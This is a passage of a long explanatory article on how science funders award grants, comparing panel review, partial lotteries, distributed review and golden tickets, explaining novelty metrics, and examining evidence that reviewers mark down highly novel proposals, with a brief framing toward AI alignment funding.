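# Do lotteries and distributed review fund more novel research? Evidence from science funders and what it means for AI alignment funding

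## How research grants are awarded and how novelty is measured

A research grant is money that a public agency or private foundation gives scientists for a project they have described in advance. Most funders choose among applications by peer review, in which other researchers judge them. In the United States alone, funders use peer review to allocate more than $40 billion of research money a year, according to Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*.

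Many researchers believe that this system favours safe work. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues give the usual explanation in their *Research funder's handbook*. When money is short, reviewers back the applications most likely to succeed, and panels agree more easily about conventional projects than about unusual ones. Some funders have responded by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Others have asked applicants to review one another's proposals. Funders of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) also have reason to care whether either change brings in more novel research. Some of them want an exploratory portfolio, a set of grants spread over varied, untried ideas, many of which they expect to fail.

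### From the call to the funding line

Suppose a biologist answers a call, a funder's published invitation to apply, with a deadline, a budget and a list of criteria. One hundred people apply, and the budget covers 20 grants. Under panel review, the funder gives the proposals to a group of invited experts, who score them, usually discuss them, and rank them. An ad hoc panel might have five to seven members, while standing committees at the big American agencies can have 30 to 50.

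Usually only a few panel members grade each proposal. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile and awards observing time instead of money, follows roughly the same steps as many grant panels. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) describes ESO's process. Three referees grade each proposal on a scale from 1 to 5 before the panel meets. ESO uses these grades to make a provisional ranking and cuts the bottom 30%. The panel then meets and grades the remaining proposals again, and ESO allocates time in order of the final ranking. According to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), members in panel review revise their scores after the discussion to produce a consensus ranking.

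If 5 is the best grade and one referee first gives the biologist a 5 while the other two give her a 2, her average is 3, and a rival with three 4s ranks well above her. The early cut may then remove her proposal before the referee who gave it a 5 can argue for it. If it survives, the panel ranks it with the rest, and the funder awards grants from the top of the list until the money runs out. The point where the money runs out is the funding line, which in this call falls between the 20th and 21st proposals.

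Rankings near the funding line are less reliable than a numbered list suggests. In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) calculate that a panel of $R$ reviewers using a scale of $\gamma$ grades can produce only $\gamma R - (R - 1)$ different averages. Three reviewers with a five-point scale can produce 13, so among 100 proposals at least eight must share an average. Reviewers tend to find most proposals good, so the crowding is probably worse towards the top. Panels generally break such ties through further discussion. Feliciani and colleagues cite studies that compared review reports and citation records for applications just above and just below the line, and these often found the two groups indistinguishable. Decisions at the line still matter a great deal, because Boudreau and colleagues report that researchers abandon between a third and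 a half of the projects that funders reject.

### Partial lotteries

In 1998 the American science journalist Daniel Greenberg proposed abolishing the panels and funding qualified applicants at random. Feliciani and colleagues know of no funder that has done so. Funders have instead adopted the partial lottery, a random draw among proposals that reviewers have judged worth funding (also called partial randomisation, focal randomisation or a modified lottery). The review before the draw is the screen, and the proposals that pass it form the fundable pool. The economist Elise Brezis described one version in 2007, in which reviewers sort proposals into those to fund, those to enter in a draw and those to reject. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first public funder to use a draw.

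In the simplest variant, every proposal that passes the screen enters the draw. If the panel in the biologist's call finds 50 proposals fundable and hers is among them, it has a 40% chance of being funded, whether the reviewers thought it the best of the 50 or the worst. The New Zealand council, the British Academy and Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund all use this variant.

Other funders pay for the best proposals outright and hold a lottery among the middle-ranked ones. A panel might pick ten winners and award ten more grants by lottery among the other 40 fundable proposals, giving each a 25% chance. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, the Austrian Science Fund and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation have used this design. It is meant to protect excellent proposals from bad luck while giving a chance to risky ones that some reviewers dislike.

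Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Research Council of Norway, draw lots only to break ties. Suppose a funder has 20 grants to award, 17 proposals are clearly above the line, and the next eight share a grade. The funder draws lots to choose three of those eight and follows the panel's judgment on all the other proposals, so chance decides three of the 20 grants. The term "lottery" is also used when the panel picks half the winners and chance decides the other ten, and when the whole fundable pool enters the draw and chance decides all 20.

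The screen matters as much as the draw, because a proposal that fails it cannot be funded. Funders set very different thresholds for it. The British Academy has indicated that it considers about half of its applications fundable, according to Golberg (2022), in *Arma 2022*, whereas Britain's Natural Environment Research Council appeared to start from the highest-rated band and work down. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, describes a "pre-lottery", in which a draw decides who may apply, so those not drawn don't spend weeks writing a proposal. Reviewers can then assess the proposals as usual.

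### Distributed review

Distributed review is a system in which everyone who applies to a call must review some of the other applications to it. It comes from astronomy, where it was proposed to reduce reviewers' workload. The astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 telescope applications. At 20 minutes each, they would take a full working week, before several days of meetings. He and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed an alternative in *Telescope time without tears* (2009). Each applicant ranks a handful of rival proposals, a formula combines these rankings into one list, and anyone who fails to review is disqualified. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports a small field experiment with the idea at that observatory. ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile that receives about 1,700 proposals per cycle, now gives each reviewer ten proposals,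 whereas its panellists used to have about 100 each.

Under distributed review, the biologist would read ten of the other 99 proposals in her call, and about ten of her competitors would read hers. In ALMA's version, no panel meets, so the reviewers would not need to reach a consensus. The funder would still rank the proposals and fund those above a line. Distributed review therefore changes who judges the proposals, while a partial lottery keeps the same reviewers and changes how the funder uses their judgments.

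### Five ways to measure novelty

*A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) defines novelty as the extent to which a contribution differs from existing knowledge. A paper can contribute a new element, such as a previously undescribed virus, or a new combination of old elements, such as the computer mouse, which combined a trackball with electronics. Most measures count new combinations because these are easier to count than new elements. Every count depends on which literature the researcher compares against, since no database covers all fields and periods.

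Boudreau and colleagues used pairs of keywords to measure the novelty of 150 research proposals at an American medical school. A professional librarian labelled each proposal with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the controlled vocabulary of about 26,600 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. A proposal with $N$ terms contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so one with 12 terms contains 66. The researchers looked up every pair in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and calculated the share that had never appeared together. If 11 of the 66 pairs are new, the share is one sixth. They then converted the shares into percentile ranks, so a proposal's score shows only how novel it is compared with the other 149.

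A new idea about terms that have already been paired does not count as novel on this measure. Thousands of papers mention insulin and inflammation together, so a startling hypothesis about how one causes the other would add no new pair. A pair may also be new because it makes no sense. Simple counting treats all new pairs alike. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) tries to fix this by also measuring how far apart two terms are in meaning, in the MeSH hierarchy and in the network of terms. MeSH does not cover fields outside the life sciences, and the keywords that authors choose are inconsistent enough to add noise.

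**Unusual combinations of cited journals.** The best-known measures read a paper's reference list. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced the approach in 2013, treating each cited journal as a stand-in for a field and asking how surprising its company is. In a later version by Lee, Walsh and Wang, the commonness of journals $i$ and $j$ in a given year is

$$\text{commonness}_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}\,N}{N_i\,N_j}$$

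where $N_{ij}$ is the number of times papers cite the two together, $N_i$ and $N_j$ count the pairs that include each journal, and $N$ counts all pairs. Take two journals that each occur in 10,000 pairs out of 10 million. Chance alone would bring them together ten times. If papers cite them together only twice, their commonness is 0.2. The paper's score comes from the tenth percentile of all its pairs, so a few odd pairings in an otherwise ordinary list can make a paper novel.

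An alternative score by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counts only journal pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, and only if later papers repeat them within three years. Because it depends on later papers, the score can't be used to assess proposals or new papers.

In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) tested whether these scores capture what experts mean by novelty. They compared the scores with tags on F1000Prime, where biomedical experts recommend papers and label them, for instance as a "new finding". A rise of one standard deviation in the commonness-based score went with 7.47% more "new finding" tags, while the Wang score mostly failed the test. An effect of 7% is small, and F1000Prime covers only papers that some expert already thought worth recommending. A more basic problem is that the works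 a paper cites may not be the source of its ideas. When Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the interviewees traced their ideas to practical problems and talks with colleagues more than to the works they cited. A radical new method looks conventional on any of these scores if its inventor cites the usual journals.

**Disruption indices.** These look forward, at how later papers cite a work. As *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) explains, one counts the later papers that cite the work but none of its references ($n_i$), those that cite both ($n_j$), and those that cite only the references ($n_k$). The index is

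$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

With counts of 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4, which means the work has largely displaced its predecessors. If a longer reference list raised $n_k$ to 120 and nothing else changed, the index would fall to 0.2, though the work would be no less original. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that because reference lists have grown for decades, the index declines over time because of how it is calculated. Gaps in the data also distort it. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum score of 1, and such gaps are more common in the early years, as *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out.

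Even a disruption index without flaws would measure how others used an idea rather than how novel it was. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) compared the index with its own standardised novelty scores and found correlations close to zero (−0.041 for one type). A raw score for recombining existing topics correlated more strongly, at 0.399. The index also has a drawback for grant research, because a rejected proposal may never lead to a paper that others can cite.

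**Reviewers' ratings.** Funders can ask experts to rate how novel a proposal is. Experts understand content that keyword counts miss, but novelty in this sense is close to surprise, which varies from reader to reader. Even general scores depend on who gives them. In the medical school experiment, the identity of the proposal explained 26% of the variation in scores and the identity of the evaluator explained 19%. The ratings are also circular if the question is whether reviewers dislike novelty, because a reviewer who dislikes a proposal may call it derivative.

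**Applicants' own descriptions.** In its scheme for bold ideas, the Volkswagen Foundation asked applicants to make the case for their project in a self-assessment of up to 300 words. Self-assessments can be informative because applicants know things about their work that nobody else does. Zhao and Zhang describe a survey by Shibayama and colleagues in which scientists rated the novelty of their own papers. When the novelty lay in theory, phenomenon or material, the ratings correlated with a measure that combined references and text. The survey did not show the same agreement for new methods. The surveyed scientists also had nothing to gain from exaggerating, whereas applicants for funding do.

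### Novelty, risk and quality

People who complain that grant panels are conservative often confuse novelty, risk and quality. Novelty is distance from what is already known, risk is the chance that the project fails, and quality includes the importance of the question and the soundness of the plan. A large trial of a familiar drug may be risky without being novel, while applying a routine laboratory test to a tissue that nobody has tested is novel but carries little risk. Novelty does tend to bring uncertainty, because nobody can sensibly estimate the odds of success for an approach without a track record.

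Quality is the hardest to measure because nobody observes it directly, often not even after the research is finished. The novelty penalty is the amount by which reviewers score a more novel proposal lower than a less novel one of otherwise similar quality, so a low score for a novel proposal shows a penalty only if the proposal was as good as its rivals. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for authors' publication records, topics and features of the proposals, but could not rule out that the most novel proposals were of lower quality on average.

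Studies of novelty also differ in which documents they measure. Funders rarely publish rejected proposals, while applicants' papers are available in databases with their keywords and references. Studies of grant schemes therefore often score the papers that applicants published before they applied, and then report whether the funder supports "novel research". But a panel could favour people with unusual publication records and still fund their most cautious proposals. It could also fund a researcher's first departure from conventional work, and a score based on past papers would count that grant as conventional. Such a score can't distinguish between two proposals from the same person in the same year. Boudreau and colleagues avoided the problem by having a librarian code the proposals rather than past papers, which is slow and requires a funder willing to share its files.

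## Four views on how to fund more novel research

Most people who want funders to support more novel research think panel review favours safe projects, but they disagree about why. Some blame the attempt to rank proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart. Others blame small panels with narrow expertise, score averaging that hides one reviewer's enthusiasm, or grant terms that encourage applicants to propose safe work. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

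### Draw lots among the good proposals

In *Research Funding*, the American microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016) make one of the standard arguments for a partial lottery. They examine the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, which designed its review panels when it could fund more than half of all applications. By 2016 some of its institutes could fund only about one in ten. Fang and Casadevall accept that experts can recognise infeasible or badly conceived proposals, but deny that experts can pick out the best tenth. They had found that, among NIH grants that reviewers placed in the top 20%, scores predicted later productivity scarcely better than chance. Their re-analysis covers only funded applications, and productivity is a poor guide to originality, but the result undermines confidence in fine rankings.

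Scores also depend on who sits on the panel. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, Shahar Avin (2018) describes how Nicholas Graves and colleagues tested this on 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. For each proposal, they redrew the panel's scores at random many times, so that one member's harsh score might count twice or not at all, and recalculated the average. About 9% of proposals scored reliably above the funding line, 61% scored reliably below it, and 29% could land on either side.

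Fang and Casadevall think this uncertainty allows bias to affect funding decisions. Each application has so few reviewers that a single low score can get it rejected when the funder pays for only one in ten. A few reviewers with strong preferences can then steer a whole field for years.

They therefore propose the simplest kind of partial lottery, in which every proposal that passes the screen enters the draw. If NIH can fund 10% of applications, the fundable pool might be the top 20 to 30%, giving each proposal in it a chance of between a third and a half. Losing proposals enter the next draw four months later without a rewrite, and each researcher may enter only one at a time. The odds would fall as losing proposals accumulate. If 25 proposals compete for ten grants, 15 carry over, and with 25 new ones in the next round the chance falls from 40% to 25% unless the screen gets stricter.

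Fang and Casadevall claim little about novelty. They call fairness the main benefit of a lottery, and only the ninth of the ten advantages they list concerns new ideas. They write that a lottery "may promote new areas of investigation" because established fields have more reviewers on panels.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* gives the fuller argument about novelty, using a computer model that represents a research field as a landscape. Each point is a possible project, similar projects lie close together, and a point's height is the value of what the project would discover. Reviewers can estimate heights only near completed projects, a limit Avin calls their vision. The simulated panel funds the highest points within its vision, while the lottery gives every candidate the same chance, including "mavericks" whose projects lie outside any reviewer's vision.

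The landscape also changes as research proceeds. Repeating a finished project is worth nothing, and a big discovery lowers the value of similar projects while raising the value of projects in another area. In *Funding Science by Lottery*, Avin illustrates such shifts with the history that led to the structure of DNA. Reviewers who judge by past successes therefore keep funding areas where the best work is already done. Over 50 simulated years on large landscapes, the lottery accumulated more valuable discoveries than the panel, even when reviewers could see two or three steps beyond past projects. A mixed rule beat the panel even when reviewers could see four or five steps. It gave half the money to the best proposals reviewers could see and distributed the rest by lottery among those they could not.

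The model's assumptions favour exploration. New hills appear at random places, so a selection rule that spreads researchers widely is likely to find them. Every researcher is equally skilled, so the panel can't do better by picking the most talented. Avin warns against basing policy on one idealised model. The model is more useful for identifying when lotteries should help, which is when a field is large compared with what reviewers can judge and when the value of ideas changes quickly. Avin would not use a lottery for a fully explored field, an enormous project that needs steady funding, or urgent work on an epidemic.

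Avin therefore proposes a different screen from Fang and Casadevall's. Reviewers would sort proposals into known high, known medium, known low and unknown merit. The funder would pay for the known high group, reject the known low, and draw lots among the known medium and the unknown. The "unknown" label matters because radically novel proposals "may appear at first incomprehensible or incompetent". Under Fang and Casadevall's scheme, a reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal can reject it before the draw.

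Other philosophers would go further. In *Selecting applications for funding*, Gillies (2014) argues that random choice would be more efficient than peer review. According to Avin, Gillies thinks that losing a rare, highly original project is far worse than occasionally funding an implausible one. Jamie Shaw considers "pure" lotteries, which skip the sorting, and weighted ones, which give some applications better odds than others.

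Even a funder that doubts all of this might run a lottery to learn what its grants achieve. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so comparing their later work shows the effect of the grant. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by lottery*, calls this perfect data for studying the impact of funding, but warns that meaningful differences may take a decade or more to appear.

### Let the applicants judge

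Advocates of distributed review blame the review panel itself. The Volkswagen Foundation tried distributed review with the Research on Research Institute, which studies how funders work. Denecke (2025), in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review*, lists the foundation's reasons. Its jury lacked some of the expertise it needed and tended towards "consensus instead of risk". Staff had to shortlist applications before the jury saw any because there were so many, and applicants received little or no feedback.

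Distributed review should help with all of these. Every new application brings new reviewers, so a proposal can have ten readers instead of three. If one of three readers changes a grade from 5 to 2, the average falls by a full point, but with ten readers it falls by 0.3. Without a meeting, a forceful reviewer can't talk the others round, and reviewers don't have to settle for the project that offends no one. Of the people the foundation asked about their expectations, 70% thought the method would select more adventurous proposals. Denecke marks both the hoped-for benefits and the reservations "to be verified". The reservations include a lack of expertise, gaming of the system and theft of ideas.

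In *Should we fund research randomly?* (2019), the philosopher Baptiste Bedessem argues for having many judges because a project's value depends on its connections to other work, which can run across disciplines. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum used a mould to investigate how genes relate to enzymes. They grew it without certain vitamins that interested food companies, so that their method would also be useful to industry. A panel of geneticists could easily have missed the project's value to industry. Bedessem would let all researchers, and perhaps citizens, list the projects they want funded, and would then fund those with the most votes.

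Bedessem uses the same premise against lotteries. If almost every project connects to existing work, he argues, few are so isolated that nobody can judge them, and a draw is a "last resort" that gives up on evaluation instead of improving it. The strength of this objection depends on how many proposals are that isolated, and he gives no count. Avin would also answer that some of the information needed to judge a project does not exist yet, so adding reviewers would not supply it.

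Having many people judge proposals may not favour novelty either. Bedessem concedes that subjects with few followers could disappear under his scheme, because it rewards projects that many people find useful. The Volkswagen Foundation combined its reviewers' grades with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest scores. This protects an applicant from one hostile rival, but it can also discard the grade of a lone enthusiastic reviewer.

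### Back one expert's enthusiasm

Some reformers trust experts but object to averaging their grades. A proposal with one 5 and two 2s has the same average as one that all three referees give a passable 3, though only the first has a referee who strongly supports it. If new ideas tend to divide experts, a funder that averages grades will keep choosing proposals that everyone finds passable.

A golden ticket lets each reviewer fund one proposal per round, whatever the other reviewers think. Suppose that one reviewer in five would give an unusual proposal a 5, the other four would give it a 2, and proposals need an average of 4 to be funded. With three randomly chosen reviewers, the proposal needs at least two enthusiasts, which has about a 10% chance of happening. With golden tickets, one enthusiast is enough, and the chance of funding rises to at most 49%. The real figure would be lower, since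 reviewers will sometimes save their ticket for a proposal they like more. The funder can limit the risk by limiting the number of tickets.

Another device gives proposals credit for disagreement. The funder might rank them by

$$\text{score} = m + \lambda s$$

where $m$ is the average grade, $s$ is the standard deviation (a measure of how far the grades spread) and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The biologist's grades have a standard deviation of 1.41, while those of her rival with three 4s have none, so she overtakes him once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.71. The formula is cruder than a ticket, however. Grades of 4, 4 and 1 have the same average and the same spread as hers, but in that case two readers liked the proposal and the third may have found a fatal flaw.

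A funder could also let one person make the whole decision. Fang and Casadevall prefer a lottery, but they point to scientific journals, where an editor who knows the subject can overrule a single negative review. Grant applicants have no such recourse. Avin mentions that the mathematician G. H. Hardy recognised Srinivasa Ramanujan's talent from a short text, and that Bertrand Russell recognised Ludwig Wittgenstein's in the same way, but adds that such hunches may often be wrong.

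Golden tickets risk favouritism, since a reviewer can use one on a friend's proposal. Defenders can reply that the funder knows who used each ticket and can question that reviewer if a choice looks odd. Tickets also can't help an idea if no expert in the field sees its merit, whereas a lottery that includes proposals of unknown merit might.

### Change what applicants dare to propose

A funder can choose only among the proposals it receives. Avin notes that researchers compromise in their proposals between what interests them and what might win money. Fang and Casadevall think intense competition makes both applicants and reviewers more cautious, and they quote the Nobel laureate Roger Kornberg, who complained that funders reject work unless it is "virtually certain of success". A biologist who believes him holds back her strangest idea and submits a sensible extension of her last paper.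 The funder would then be choosing among sensible extensions whether it used a panel, distributed review or a lottery.

On this view, the terms of grants do much to discourage novel research. A researcher on a short grant soon has to apply again, and a failed experiment gives her little to show. Avin argues that if funders penalised scientists who did not deliver what they promised, they would often punish people who had given an honest estimate of an uncertain project, and the next round of proposals would be safer. The usual remedies are longer grants and funding for people instead of projects. *Fund people, not projects IV*, a post on the personal blog Nintil, conjectures that labs free of the grant system might explore riskier ideas.

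Writing applications also takes time that researchers could spend exploring. In a survey of Australian applicants that Avin reports, a new proposal took 38 working days on average. The survey's researchers estimated the total for one funding round at 550 working years, worth 14% of the funder's budget. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom used the economic theory of contests to analyse grant competitions and concluded that a partial lottery could reduce this burden (University of Washington, 2019). They think grants based on a researcher's past record could also reduce it, if the funder makes separate arrangements for newcomers.

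Secure funding could also reduce novelty. In Avin's simulation, funding only the original researchers produced relatively little, because established researchers stay near their old projects while newcomers try neglected ones. The model leaves out the skills and equipment that a stable laboratory builds up, so its result is not conclusive. The selection rule may also matter because it affects what people submit. Applicants are cautious partly because they expect cautious panels, so they might start submitting odd ideas if they believed that a lottery or a golden ticket gave those ideas a fair chance.

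### Why some would keep ordinary panels

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, defended peer review in 1962 while accepting that it would be somewhat conservative. As Avin summarises him, Polanyi saw that the more original a project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible. He was willing to lose an occasional good original idea to "prevent the adulteration of science by cranks and dabblers".

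*Sceptics and champions*, by Davies and Ingram, cites a 2023 review for UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, which concluded that panels reliably identify the very best applications and the unsuitable ones but tend to decide arbitrarily in the "upper-midfield". Avin had written in 2018 that there was no evidence that scores were reliable in any range. If the British review is right, it supports using expert judgement at the top and bottom of the ranking and a lottery only in between.

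A second defence is that a lottery is unfair to the better applicant. Even when scores are noisy, the higher-scoring of two proposals near the funding line is more likely to be the better one. Critics likewise argued that a draw wronged the stronger candidate when Conall Boyle proposed lotteries for school places in 1998. When Davies and Ingram used a partial lottery to award money inside the University of Leeds, one applicant disliked that "part of the process would be governed by chance rather than merit".

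In reply, Boyle proposed a lottery in which higher scores bring better odds. In his example, a school with places for 25% of candidates admits the top 5% outright, rejects the bottom 55%, and divides the rest into four bands. It draws three quarters of the lowest band by lot, adds them to the next band, draws three quarters of that group, and so on upwards. Candidates in the top band then have a 75% chance and those in the bottom band about 32%. He also questioned whether the error is random. A test that consistently underrates unusual minds treats them unfairly every time, and a panel that penalises novelty would do the same to novel proposals.

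Public funders also have to give reasons for their decisions. Douglas (2026) sorts research into six kinds with different aims and beneficiaries, and argues that such a clear structure makes it possible to account for billions of taxpayers' dollars and may help keep politics out of science funding. A funder can explain why it uses a lottery, but not why one applicant won the draw and another lost. In Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders*, one interviewee dreaded newspaper reports that his organisation was "gambling with the research funding". James Wilsdon, who carried out the underlying study, said funders feared giving up the expertise on which their authority rests.

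Supporters of lotteries answer that panel decisions already depend a good deal on chance, though this is hidden, and that admitting it would be more honest. Fang and Casadevall add that a draw would show politicians how much good research goes unfunded. Some people worry that careless applicants would win and waste their grants. Avin replies that panels fund failures too, and suggests annual reports and spot checks.

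### Five questions that divide the views

The disagreements come down to five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **Do reviewers mark novelty down?** The case for changing the selection rule is much weaker if panels score novel and conventional proposals of the same quality alike. The shortage of novel research would then more likely begin with what applicants choose to submit.

2. **If they do, is that a mistake?** Polanyi would accept some loss of original work and Gillies would not. Much depends on how novel projects turn out compared with the safer ones that take their place.

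3. **Can a draw undo it?** Fang and Casadevall's lottery can help only those proposals that pass the screen. Avin's category of unknown merit and Shaw's pure lottery are attempts to reach the others.

4. **Do applicants judge novelty differently from panels when they act as reviewers?** More readers and no meeting should weaken the pull towards consensus. But applicants come from the same fields as panel members and may share their tastes, and they are competing for the same money.

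5. **Do individual discretion and the terms of the grant do more than any change in how funders rank or draw?** If applicants hold back their boldest ideas, a funder may gain more from golden tickets or longer grants than from a lottery. It would also need to know whether applicants respond to a new selection rule by proposing different work.

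## Whether expert reviewers mark down novel proposals

The argument for changing how funders choose research rests on the premise that reviewers mark down novel proposals. The most direct test is the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who found a large penalty for the most novel proposals, though its size depends heavily on how they adjusted for other differences between proposals. Studies of a Swiss and a European funding scheme also found that researchers with novel publication records were less likely to win grants than otherwise similar applicants. Journals show the opposite pattern, and in the largest study editors were more likely to accept the more novel manuscripts.

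### How the medical school experiment worked

The researchers built their experiment into a real call for research on endocrine disease (disorders of the hormone system). The school asked for ideas and hypotheses, not full project plans, so each proposal had a single author and was about six pages long. The best 12 of the 150 proposals won $2,500 each and a better chance in a second round, which offered $1 million in seed grants.

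The researchers invited 180 members of the school's faculty to review, and 142 agreed. About a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had not but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to the subject. Each reviewer received 15 proposals chosen at random, for a total of 2,130 reviews, or about 14 per proposal. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities, and reviewers worked alone without knowing who the other reviewers were. They rated each proposal's likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

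In an ordinary panel, someone chooses which experts read which proposals, so specialists might give lower scores than outsiders because they were sent weaker proposals. Assigning proposals to reviewers at random rules out that explanation.

### Reviewers score their own field more harshly

Intellectual distance is how far a reviewer's field is from the subject of the proposal. Boudreau and colleagues measured it by comparing the MeSH terms on a proposal with those on the reviewer's papers, then ranking all the reviewer-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. About 14 people scored each proposal, so the researchers could compare the scores that close and distant reviewers gave the same proposal.

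The most distant reviewers scored proposals 1.10 points higher than the closest ones. The estimate fell to 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.33, after the researchers adjusted for some reviewers being stricter overall. (The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate.) Scores rose steadily with distance, and the researchers found no sign that the effect differed between senior and junior reviewers or between men and women.

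Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws. An outsider can see why a cure for a disease would matter, but may not know that the proposed test gives false results in half of all patients. The researchers also ranked the proposals using only the score from the reviewer whose expertise was closest to each one. On average, a proposal's rank differed by 32 positions from its rank based on all its reviewers. Some of that difference is noise, because one person's score is less stable than the average of 14.

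A reviewer's distance from a proposal's field can affect fairness even when novelty plays no part. If the biologist's proposal goes to three close specialists and her rival's goes to three outsiders, her score could be almost a point lower for that reason alone. In real panels, though, closeness can also help an applicant. Boudreau and colleagues cite work by Danielle Li on NIH panels, which found that applicants who cited panel members' research were more likely to win a grant. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together, and either fact could explain why Li found the opposite effect.

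### The penalty for the most novel proposals

Novelty is harder to study than distance, because researchers can randomise who reads a proposal but not how novel it is. Comparing reviewers of the same proposal doesn't help either, since they have all read the same idea. Boudreau and colleagues therefore compared different proposals and adjusted for other ways in which they differed. In simplified form, their model was

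$$\text{score}_{ij} = \delta\,\text{novelty}_i + \theta X_i + r_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\text{novelty}_i$ is the percentile rank of proposal $i$, running from near 0 to 1, and $r_j$ captures how strict reviewer $j$ usually is. $X_i$ stands for a list of controls, which included the author's publications and citations, the proposal's topics, its length, its numbers of references and figures, and whether it opened with an introduction. The last term is whatever remains unexplained. The researchers had all these details only for applicants from the school itself, which cut the sample from 2,130 pairs to 689.

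Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by an estimated 2.67 points out of ten ($\delta$, standard error 0.64), with a likely range of about 1.4 to 3.9 points. Even a 1.4-point drop would be enough to deny funding to a proposal near the funding line.

The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the rest, scores rose with novelty, which makes sense because a proposal that adds nothing new is hardly worth funding. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge unfamiliar ideas by what they already know, which works for small departures but misleads them about large ones. If so, the biologist would score higher by adding an unusual twist to a familiar project, but lower if she proposed something her reviewers couldn't relate to anything they know.

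### How far to trust the estimate

Without controls, the penalty is only 0.25 points (standard error 0.20), too small to distinguish from zero. The small standard error suggests that this estimate uses all 2,130 pairs. If so, the gap between −0.25 and −2.67 reflects a change of sample as well as the added controls.

Boudreau and colleagues regard the controls as a strength. Adding more of them generally made the penalty larger, and further measures of the author's record moved it to −3.10. If novel proposals were just worse, one would expect the penalty to shrink as the model accounted for more differences in quality. The controls explained 43% of the variation in scores, compared with 48% for a model that gave every proposal its own term, so unmeasured quality seems to explain little of the variation.

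That argument is weaker than it looks. At 14 reviewers per proposal, the 689 pairs cover only about 49 proposals. Proposals in the call had about 12 topic terms on average, so a model that controls for topics can have enough controls to closely fit the differences between so few proposals, whether or not those controls measure quality. Novelty also takes only about 49 separate values in this sample, so the standard error probably understates the uncertainty. Other estimates from the same model are hard to believe as effects, such as a gain of 1.85 points for opening with an introduction and a loss of 1.12 points for each figure.

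An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), reported that a rise of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or seven places out of 150. By the 2016 estimate, the same increase lowers the score by about 0.77 points, which would probably move a mid-ranked proposal down much more than seven places. Both versions found a penalty, but of different sizes. The working paper also found that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

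Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel work may have a lower expected value, so even a precise estimate would not show that the reviewers were wrong.

### Do specialists punish novelty more than outsiders?

Boudreau and colleagues found no significant change in the penalty for novelty with the reviewer's distance from the subject. The interaction term, which measures this change, was −0.38, with a standard error of 1.06. The penalty could have differed because specialists may dislike novel work that threatens their own research, while outsiders may miss its point. If it had, a funder might have been able to avoid it by choosing different reviewers.

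This null result is very imprecise, with a likely range of about −2.5 to +1.7. If the closest reviewers take 2.67 points off the most novel proposal, the data are consistent with the most distant reviewers taking off anywhere from about 1 to 5 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether bringing in outsiders would help or hurt novel proposals. It also gives only weak support to the researchers' claim that reviewers were not protecting their own work from novel rivals.

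*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022), a working paper on European grants, cites the experiment as evidence that reviewers close to the applicant's area give novel research lower scores. This overstates the result, which was that close reviewers gave lower scores to proposals in general.

### Do novel proposals divide reviewers?

The arguments against averaging scores and for golden tickets rest on the assumption that novel proposals divide reviewers. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) likewise describes novel ideas as less likely to win consistently high ratings.

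The medical school data do not support that assumption. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest, and when they modeled the spread as a function of novelty, they found no effect. Reviewers seem to have scored the most novel proposals lower while agreeing about them as much as about the others. The reviewers worked alone, however, so the result does not show what happens when they learn one another's opinions.

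*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether reviewers change their scores after seeing scores from others. The experiments used two grant competitions at a research university, with more than $250,000 in awards at stake. They involved 369 reviewers from seven universities and 97 projects, for a total of 761 reviewer-project pairs. Reviewers were randomly assigned to see scores that were either higher or lower than their own, and could then change their scores.

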